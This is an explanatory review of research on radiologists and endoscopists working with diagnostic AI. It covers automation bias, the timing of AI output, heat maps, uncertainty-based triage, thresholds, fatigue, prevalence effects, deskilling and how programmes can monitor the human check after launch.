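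In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The first group agreed with 71% of the AI's flags and the second with 65%. For findings that needed urgent care, timing made almost no difference (67% and 65%).

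On the findings with the clearest right answers, the radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong and 94% of the time when it was right. The other group scored 62% and 96%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that committing first reduces the influence of good advice as well as bad advice.

The radiologists who committed first hardly ever changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560 and deferred to the AI in only about 5% of their disagreements with it, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people typically give independent advice about 30% of the weight in a final estimate, when about half would usually be rational.

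In the Milan experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, by contrast, radiologists switched to the AI's wrong advice in about a third of the altered cases even when they had judged the mammogram first. The wrong advice was only one category away from the AI's original recommendation, which may have made it easier to accept than a reversal from "absent" to "present". Radiologists in PRAIM also changed many of their assessments when the AI flagged examinations they had just cleared.

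A programme depends much less on readers correcting themselves if they record their judgement before seeing the AI's result and any disagreement goes to someone else. ScreenTrustCAD worked roughly this way. The recorded judgements could also serve as the unaided readings in an audit like the one Amoei and colleagues propose.

The veterinary radiologists who committed to a reading first took about as long per image as the others. But they found the AI less useful, which could matter if readers are free to ignore it. MASAI's compromise of showing the score early and the marks late may work well, but the trial didn't compare it with any other order.

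### Scores, marks and heat maps

A mark can influence a reader more than the score behind it justifies. In the veterinary study, the AI showed its confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw this output from the start reported 20% of the findings scored 55 to 59% and 48% of those scored 60 to 65%. The scores were nearly the same, so the triangle probably accounts for much of that jump. The increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who committed to their own reading before seeing the output.

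The size of a mark may matter too. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers using older detection software recalled healthy women more often when the marks were larger. Larger marks may have surrounded more suspicious tissue, so this doesn't prove that size changed the decision. *The message matters* reports that the wording of a yes-or-no recommendation can also affect how well people detect rare cancers.

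Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that an AI score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know how often women with similar scores turned out to have cancer.

The Milan study, published in *European Radiology* as *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), included a round of reading in which a heat map showed what had most influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope gives the share of altered cases in which the radiologists followed the wrong advice:

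| | AI advice only | AI advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, all six radiologists | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Advice shown first, the two least experienced | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Advice shown after their own reading, all six | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heat maps reduced the number of altered cases in which the junior radiologists followed the wrong advice from 25 to 12 out of 60, which is still one in five. These figures come from two radiologists.

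The study may overstate the benefit of heat maps. Every radiologist read with heat maps in the last of three rounds, at least a month after the previous one, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the AI or the images.

The researchers also created the errors by changing the AI's recommendation. If they left the heat maps unchanged, a map could contradict the false recommendation and give the error away. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look convincing. Pesapane himself cautions that heat maps can have this effect, and that they show which parts of the image the AI relied on but not why.

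Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit for four radiologists who judged cropped images of suspicious findings. They did not have to search for the findings themselves. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, specialists disagreed with the AI's heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed with them perfectly 22.2% of the time. In the diabetic eye experiment by Sayres and colleagues, heat maps added little to the predicted grades.

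Heat maps are more promising for judging an alarm than for catching a miss, because if the AI detected nothing suspicious in the area of a tumour, colouring the areas it used is unlikely to lead a reader there. A short reason for each alarm might also help readers judge it. Labelling each box as a mass or a calcification, which the London software didn't do, would be a simple improvement to test.

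### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

A programme can also use an AI's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide which examinations people read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of this by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center on 41,469 past Dutch examinations. When the estimated uncertainty was low, the AI's score alone determined whether the woman was recalled. When it was high, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

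They tried eight measures of uncertainty. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* explains that some used Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the network many times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary. Others used the predicted probability directly. The best measure was the entropy of the mean probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, the entropy is:

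−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when *p* is 50% and approaches 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 100%. At 5%, it is about 0.29. So "uncertain" here means that the probability is in a middle range.

| | Two radiologists for everyone | AI decides when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

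An AI deciding every case alone would have needed 52.8 recalls per 1,000 to find about as many cancers as two radiologists. The uncertainty measure separated stronger predictions from weaker ones, with an area under the curve of 0.96 for predictions rated certain and 0.87 for those rated uncertain.

The researchers also tried a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty and sent the highest-scoring examinations to radiologists. To match normal screening, radiologists would still have had to read 91.1% of examinations. Comparing the two rules doesn't isolate the value of measuring uncertainty, because the uncertainty rule also let the AI recall women whose cancers the radiologists had missed. Under the simpler rule the AI could only clear women, so it could miss cancers but not detect additional ones.

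The AI confidently cleared one woman whose cancer, a ductal carcinoma in situ, had been found in the original screening, though the first radiologist had missed it too. With no human reading, nobody could have caught the AI's error. The AI would also have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review those too, which would add only four or five examinations per 1,000 women screened.

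The examinations left for people would be harder than average. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was uncertain. Cancer was about as common in these examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in those where the AI was confident (9.8 per 1,000), so radiologists wouldn't be reading a set from which the AI had removed most of the cancers. But because the remaining examinations would be harder, reading 38% fewer probably wouldn't save radiologists 38% of their time. The simulation also reused decisions that radiologists had made while reading the normal mixture, and they might behave differently if every case were difficult.

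### Where to set the threshold

Moving the AI's threshold changes both of the human reader's jobs. The table takes a hypothetical 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer, and applies the error rates that Zeng and colleagues pooled for Transpara at thresholds of 3 and 9.

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 7,200 | 1,100 |
| Correct alarms | 58 | 48 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 0.8% (1 in 125) | 4.2% (1 in 24) |
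| Cancers without an alarm | 2 | 12 |
| Chance that an examination without an alarm shows cancer | 1 in 1,371 | 1 in 738 |

At the higher threshold, each alarm is about five times as likely to indicate cancer, but human readers have to notice six times as many cancers without an alarm.

Which threshold loses fewer cancers depends on the readers. Suppose that at a threshold of 9 they catch half of the unmarked cancers and wrongly dismiss 5% of the correct alarms. They lose about eight cancers, six unmarked and two dismissed. If they also catch half at a threshold of 3, they lose one of the two unmarked cancers, so the lower threshold loses fewer cancers overall only if they dismiss fewer than about 13% of the correct alarms. That could be difficult when 124 of every 125 alarms are false.

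Extra marks also take time. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, AuntMinnie reports. Some of that gap may be because the images with more marks were more complicated. Extra marks also reduce trust, as the London readers' complaints about calcifications showed.

Radiologists may accept an AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, which would be a reason to prefer a lower threshold. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists agreed with 97% of the negative results and 84% of the positive results from AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The paper interprets this as readier acceptance of negatives but, as with the doctors in Navarre, we would expect high agreement on negative results when most patients are healthy.

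The case for a low threshold is much stronger if nobody reads the unflagged examinations. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* estimated that leaving out examinations with scores of 5 or less would cut the reading by 47% but exclude 7% of the examinations with cancer. Leaving out only those with scores of 1 or 2 would cut the reading by 17% and exclude 1% of the examinations with cancer. If a radiologist still reads everything, the programme can tolerate more AI misses, though perhaps not many more. Taib and colleagues argue that thresholds should be calibrated for reading with AI, since their readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI left unmarked when they used it.

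As a safeguard, *TRUST* (2026) proposes using exact binomial confidence bounds to set an upper limit on the cancer rate among examinations that the AI dismisses without a human reader. For example, if a programme followed up 3,000 dismissed examinations and found no cancer, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. The guarantee applies only while new images resemble those used to set the threshold. Kelly and colleagues found a shift in live use large enough to require recalibration.

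### Teaching readers how the AI fails

Readers learn very little about an AI's misses from experience alone, because misses that a reader could catch are so rare. A practice set of 50 such cases from past screening would include about as many as a London reader would see in 25 years, and readers could check the right answer immediately.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a brief note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, a department would have a record of how the tool performs on its own patients. His team also calls for training on common AI failures and teaching based on disagreements. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, also recommend targeted training, along with standard reading procedures. These proposals are sensible, but none of the experiments above tested whether practice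 on known AI misses helps screening radiologists catch more such errors.

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that telling people how accurate the software is could make their decisions worse. The experiment used 200 mammograms, and the researchers had added a cancer to 12 of them. However, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that the way researchers described the software's fallibility could improve detection. Both experiments used tumours that people without medical training could recognise, so radiologists may respond differently.

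In the Strasbourg experiment, Sossavi and colleagues told all the second readers the AI's expected accuracy, so the study can't show whether this information helped.

A practice set could also do harm if it contained too many AI errors. Readers might learn to distrust every all-clear and recall more healthy women, or become alert only to the kinds of cancer in the set. Including many cases the AI judged correctly would reduce the first risk. A programme could evaluate the training by randomly assigning readers to have it immediately or a few months later, then testing both groups on a fresh set of AI misses and correct all-clears before the second group starts.

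## Keeping attention and skill, from one reading session to years of use

A reader who has practised on known AI misses still has to stay alert through an ordinary working day, and attention may fade within a session. When AI sorts the examinations, it also changes how often a reader encounters a cancer, which can change how hard the reader looks. Over months or years, a reader who relies on the software may lose some unaided skill (deskilling). The direct evidence from AI-assisted screening is mainly about sorting, and even there researchers have counted the cancers in each group without testing how the sorting affects readers.

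### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, trace the idea of a vigilance decrement to radar operators in the Second World War, who began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one, and their performance also dropped after half an hour. Many laboratory experiments have since found the same pattern. Some safety rules rely on it, such as European airports' limits on how long baggage screeners can look at X-ray images without a break.

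In English breast screening, the two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order. If attention fades, both are least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having the second reader start from the other end would help. A computer randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to be read in the same order or opposite orders.

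Reading in opposite orders made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, and recalls and disagreements barely changed. The interval for the difference in detection runs from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women to four more, which excludes the five more the researchers had hoped for. But a typical batch held only 35 women and took perhaps 40 minutes, so readers' performance had little time to decline.

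Readers often read several batches in a row, and the software recorded the time of every decision. The 2024 analysis used those times to follow 360 readers through up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% by the 100th woman and 3.24% by the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Sensitivity did not change significantly, so overall the readers became more accurate as they went on.

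Harder cases at the start of each batch can't explain this, because the pattern was the same when readers went through the batch backwards. It also held among sessions of the same length, so a tendency for fast readers who recall few women to work longer sessions doesn't explain it either.

The finding on missed cancers is less certain than the one on false alarms. According to the paper, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, or forty such steps, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds of detection, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The study found no clear decline in detection, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

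Norwegian data show the same trend. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by position in the batch. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' summary, correct recalls had fallen by 5% and false alarms by 19% by the 100th examination. Over 100 women, the English estimate compounds to a fall of about 4%. The effect may well be the same small one in both studies, although only the Norwegian result was distinguishable from chance.

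The likeliest explanation is that readers become more reluctant to recall anyone, and that their ability to tell cancer from normal tissue hardly changes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures the ability by

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reader who demands stronger evidence before recalling a woman gains specificity and loses sensitivity, while d′ stays the same. In English sessions that followed at least eight hours without reading, specificity was 95.3% over the first 30 women and 96.5% from the 91st to the 200th. If a reader started with a sensitivity of 75% and d′ did not change, that gain in specificity would cost about five points of sensitivity. A loss of this size fits comfortably within the English interval.

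Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work through up to 200 mammograms without interruption if they want to. This is reasonable advice for ordinary double reading. Unlike a radar signal, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, and readers who set their own pace can slow down or stop when they're tired.

It's less clear that the advice applies to someone checking an AI. The English readers judged each woman from scratch, without AI. They also wanted to recall about one woman in 25, so they regularly had something to decide. A reader going through examinations that the software has tagged as normal has much less to decide. The cancers an AI misses tend to be faint, so a reader who grows reluctant to act on weak signs could miss a larger share of them than of cancers in general. Pace may matter too. In one airport study, baggage screeners' performance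 declined over time only when the images came quickly, and programmes bring in AI partly so that people can read faster.

None of the AI screening studies described so far has reported results by how far into a session each case was read. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared procedures early and late in a doctor's day at a Montreal hospital.

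| Share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma | First three procedures | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The benefit of the AI had disappeared by the fourth procedure. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors tire of the alerts, but they give no figures in their abstract on how doctors responded to individual alerts. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two trends is also just within the range of chance. Later in the day, doctors with AI did about as well as those without it, so the AI did not make tired doctors perform worse.

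### One pile with many cancers and one with almost none

The prevalence effect appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they like. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, searchers seem to give up on each image sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in places they had never looked at directly.

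Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 American radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the experiment. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

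The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the experiment harmed nobody, so the radiologists may have recalled more freely there. They did raise somewhat more false alarms in the experiment (27% against 20%), although this could be chance. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which is true but doesn't rule out freer recall in the experiment. They also acknowledge laboratory work by David Gur's group in which prevalence did not change radiologists' overall accuracy. A later analysis of those data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted, which fits a change of threshold. The evidence that rarity makes readers more reluctant to recall is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect in real screening is uncertain.

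AI sorting can change prevalence far more than Evans and colleagues did, as the totals from Germany's PRAIM study show (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software classified every examination, including those that radiologists read without its help, so the counts below combine both groups.

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal | All |
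|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 262,055 | 199,763 | 461,818 |
| Cancers detected | 45 | 2,836 | 2,881 |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.17 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Examinations per cancer | 5,823 | 70 | 160 |
| Recalls per cancer | 68 | 6 | 7 |

These figures count only detected cancers. If radiologists overlooked many in the tagged exams, the true cancer rate in those exams is higher, though it would still be very low.

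In a session of 200 examinations, a reader would normally find about one cancer. If all the examinations were untagged, the reader would find nearly three. If all were tagged, the reader would find one cancer in about 29 sessions. Someone who read 5,000 tagged examinations a year would find a cancer about once every 14 months.

The prevalence experiments suggest that this reader would search less and dismiss more, and experience would reinforce both habits. Of every 68 women whom radiologists recalled from the tagged pile, 67 did not have cancer, so a reader who follows up recalls will learn that disagreeing with the tag is nearly always a mistake. Because that lesson is correct on average, it is hard to set aside for the rare woman whose tag is wrong. But nobody has tested readers at a prevalence this low, and the effect may not keep growing, since a reader who already expects almost no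 cancers at 6 per 1,000 may not behave very differently at 0.17 per 1,000.

The other pile is unlikely to eliminate the prevalence effect, because cancer is still rare in it, at 14 per 1,000. Evans and colleagues thought that raising prevalence from 0.3% to 1% would have little influence on readers, and the German sorting raises it by a smaller factor. Readers might still benefit from seeing cancer more often and having more time for each examination. But this pile contains fewer easy images, so it may tire them sooner.

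It makes numerical sense to concentrate on the examinations the AI has not tagged as normal, because they contain most of the cancers. If radiologists had found no cancers in the tagged examinations, they would have missed 45. Finding 1.6% more cancers in the untagged ones would have made up for that. But this depends on the AI continuing to sort well. If an update or a new X-ray machine caused the software to tag many more cancers as normal, those cancers would be in the examinations where readers have the least reason to expect them.

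A programme could mix the tagged examinations with the rest. That would restore the usual rhythm of a session, but readers who can see the tag would still expect to find little in the tagged images. Hiding the tag would solve this but lose the time the tag saves. Sorting by the AI's uncertainty, as in the Dutch simulation by Verboom's team, avoids most of the problem because cancer was about equally common in the examinations left for people. Evans and colleagues note that in laboratory searches, a burst of images with many targets can also make people more alert to rare targets afterwards. None of these measures has been tested in a trial of AI-assisted screening.

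### What repeated measurements exist

Finding out whether reliance on an AI grows requires repeated measurements of the same readers, including how often they agree with it, how long they take and what they find without it. None of the mammography, retinal or cervical studies described so far has published such measurements. The PRAIM researchers say their data come from a learning phase and expect that radiologists' behaviour might change. Any change would be hard to attribute to the radiologists alone, because Vara updated its product ten times during the study and changed the AI models three times.

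The MASAI trial allows a rough comparison over time. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) gives enough detail on the first 80,033 women to subtract them from the final totals. That leaves about 94 cancers in the AI group and 58 in the control group among the last 26,000 women. The AI group's advantage therefore grew from about 20% in the first part of the trial to about 60% in the last part.

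With so few cancers, the increase could be due to chance, but it isn't a sign that readers got worse. It is also weak evidence of how well they catch the AI's errors, because detection could rise if radiologists acted on more of the AI's correct alarms, even if they caught fewer of the cancers it missed.

### Colonoscopy and the question of lost skill

The best-known evidence on deskilling again comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction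 to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

The same 19 doctors performed both sets of colonoscopies, and each had already done more than 2,000. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

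This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the extra workload could have lowered detection. The additional patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

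The results with AI switched on are the best reason for doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they had AI, also below the 28.4% they had found before without it. If the patients were comparable and the AI helped, detection with AI should have gone up. One explanation is that patients or working conditions changed and lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that the doctors' own detection fell so far that the AI only partly made up for it. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have been using AI on other days. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

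Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were switching between days with AI and days without it, and may have searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the AI to draw a box. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń's team called their own study hypothesis-generating.

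A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

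| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

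The Norwegian trial isn't a strict replication, as Pedersen and colleagues explain. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so a habit of relying on it would have been at its strongest, and it might fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would have missed a loss of skill at finding smaller ones. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it and are a weak test of whether dependence erodes skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and they may have been improving anyway.

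Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. Their hospital in Yokohama, Japan, put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and they tracked detection in rooms with and without it from 2021 to 2023 in 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them up in the rooms without AI. Three years of follow-up is more useful than three months, but it also gave doctors time to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

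Sánchez searched the literature until August 2026 but found only the Polish study on unaided skill after AI use, missing the other two. Together, the three studies don't establish that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy. Still, the Polish result is reason to take seriously the possibility that people search less well on days when a familiar AI is off.

These colonoscopy findings may not apply to mammography. In colonoscopy, the doctor searches live, steering the camera and exposing the bowel wall, and adenomas turn up in about a quarter of patients. A radiologist reads still images and rarely finds cancer. Loss of practice might therefore matter more in mammography, but it might also matter less, because most radiologists in the trials still read every image themselves.

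Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never develop the unaided skill that older colleagues could lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helped these doctors while they used it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research. The same evidence is missing in breast screening, where MASAI relied mostly on radiologists with more than five years' experience.

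The rarity of cancer also explains why colonoscopy has these studies and mammography doesn't. In the Polish comparison, 19 doctors found adenomas in 371 patients over 1,443 procedures. At the German detection rate, radiologists would have to read about 60,000 mammograms without AI to find as many cancers. A test set rich in cancers would need far fewer images, although people read differently when they know they are being tested. Either way, a programme could start using AI at its sites on randomly chosen dates and measure unaided reading at all of them throughout. An event like the Polish suspension would then affect both sites with AI and sites without it, so researchers could separate its effect from the AI's.

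## Monitoring the human check after launch and deciding when to change it

The Vara software went through ten updates during the PRAIM study, so radiologists who got used to it at the start may have been checking a quite different system by the end. New X-ray machines and new staff can also affect the human check, so a programme has to keep measuring it after launch. None of the studies described so far tested a complete procedure for this, but together they used most of its parts.

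### Separate records for the AI and the reader

For every examination, the programme should store the AI's score and marks, the software version, the threshold and the X-ray machine. It should separately store the reader's decisions before (if the arrangement allows that) and after seeing the AI's output, and the reason for any arbitration decision. The final decision alone can't show whether a person corrected the AI, agreed with it or gave up a correct judgement because of it.

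The records should also list examinations the AI never read. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software used in a Swiss programme failed to process 485 of 28,016 mammograms, and that one site's machine was incompatible with it until September 2023. If nobody notices such a gap, some women may get one human reader and no AI.

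Many services aren't ready to keep these records. Kelly and colleagues interviewed nine NHS services, and eight relied on paper to show which reading came next. The national screening software couldn't store AI results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't supply. Staff also valued the paper as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result, so a digital system would have to prevent that error too.

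Besides following up AI alarms that the reader overruled, the programme should track the women whom both the AI and the reader cleared. If any of these women develop cancer, radiologists should review their earlier screening images.

### Rereading examinations that everyone cleared

A programme could find some misses sooner by having another radiologist reread a random sample of cleared examinations. But misses are so rare that the sample has to be huge.

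Results from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate roughly how many cancers a radiologist would spot in examinations that the AI scores as low risk. The study ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave about 80,000 of them a low score (1 to 7), and 67 of those women had an interval cancer within two years. Reviews cited in the paper class 20 to 30% of interval cancers as missed at screening. That would be 13 to 20 of the 67, or about two per 10,000 low-score examinations. A radiologist who doesn't know that a cancer is there would spot fewer, so one or two per 10,000 is a reasonable guess.

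If the miss rate is *p*, rereading *n* examinations finds *n* × *p* misses on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Rereadings needed | 1 miss per 10,000 | 2 misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To find five misses on average | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| For a 95% chance of at least one | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| For a 95% chance of at least five | 92,000 | 46,000 |

Rereading 50,000 mammograms would take about 570 hours at 41 seconds each, the reading time measured in Bergen. Finding five misses among them would still be too few to reveal a trend, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000. Reviewing interval cancers takes far less work, since radiologists would look at 67 old mammograms instead of 80,000, but those cancers can take two years to appear.

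Random rereading is more useful for catching a large failure quickly. If a faulty update raised the rate to one miss in 500, 1,500 rereadings would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. It therefore makes sense to reread more examinations in the weeks after an update or a change of machine, and fewer at other times. The sample should include some recalled examinations, so that the rereaders don't assume every image is normal.

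In eye screening, missed disease is common enough that rereading a small random sample, like the one in India, is practical. Among the visits that EyeArt cleared in the London comparison of eight systems, about 42 in 10,000 involved referable disease, so a sample of 1,200 would contain about five such visits.

### Inserting cancers that the AI is known to miss

A faster way to test the readers is to mix known cases into their normal work. The programme would choose past mammograms with cancers that the AI doesn't mark but a good reader can find, and show them with the AI's usual output. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this without AI, adding 50 cancer cases to an American clinic's workload.

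About 100 such readings would measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, a programme would need about 100 readings before the fall and 100 after it. Twenty readers who each read five inserted cases a year would provide 100 readings annually. The programme would need somewhat more than these estimates because several readings of the same image aren't independent. Samples of this size are enough to judge a team, but five readings a year are too few to judge an individual.

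Inserting cases also changes the conditions being measured. One inserted cancer per 1,000 examinations tagged normal would raise the cancer rate in that group about sevenfold, from the PRAIM rate of 0.17 per 1,000 to 1.17. Readers might become more alert, which would be good for patients, but the result would then apply only to a programme that keeps inserting cases. Staff must make sure that an inserted case never triggers a letter to a real woman.

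### Limits that trigger a review

Kelly and colleagues set limits in advance for their test at 12 London sites, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024. The AI's recall rate could be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. The team used recall rates because it would take too long to learn who had cancer. The AI's recall rate far exceeded the limit at both services, so the team raised the AI's recall threshold.

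| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, first threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, first threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

The change brought the first service to the limit but left the second well outside it, so one adjustment may not be enough.

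Recall rates are useful for monitoring because changes in them show up quickly. An AI that normally recalls 6.5% of women would flag 65 in 1,000, and chance would rarely take that above 88, so a rise to 11%, or 110 women, would be noticeable after 1,000 women. Screening would find about eight cancers in the same 1,000 women, and chance could easily make that four or 13, which would hide a serious fall in detection.

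Checking that the AI works equally well for different ethnic or social groups takes longer still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the detection rate in their own data, the number would be closer to 19,000 to 25,000. Their London test included 73 cancers in all.

These limits are for monitoring the AI. To monitor the human readers, a programme can track the share of AI alarms they act on and how often they recall women whom the AI has cleared. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer recalled 123 of every 10,000 women tagged normal, and a fall below 90 would be unlikely by chance. Only one or two of the 123 would have cancer, so the fall could mean either fewer needless recalls or less careful reading. Inserting more known cases would help show which.

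The programme should also decide beforehand what to do when it crosses a limit. For example, it could bring back a second human reader for the affected machine until it finds the cause.

### New machines and new software versions

The London thresholds were too low partly because the team had set them using images from about 2016. The centres had since replaced some machines, and their readers had become less inclined to recall women. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

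Blum and colleagues found a larger difference between manufacturers. They ran ProFound AI, which is licensed for all three machines in the table, on 22,673 mammograms and looked for the score threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
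| Women flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
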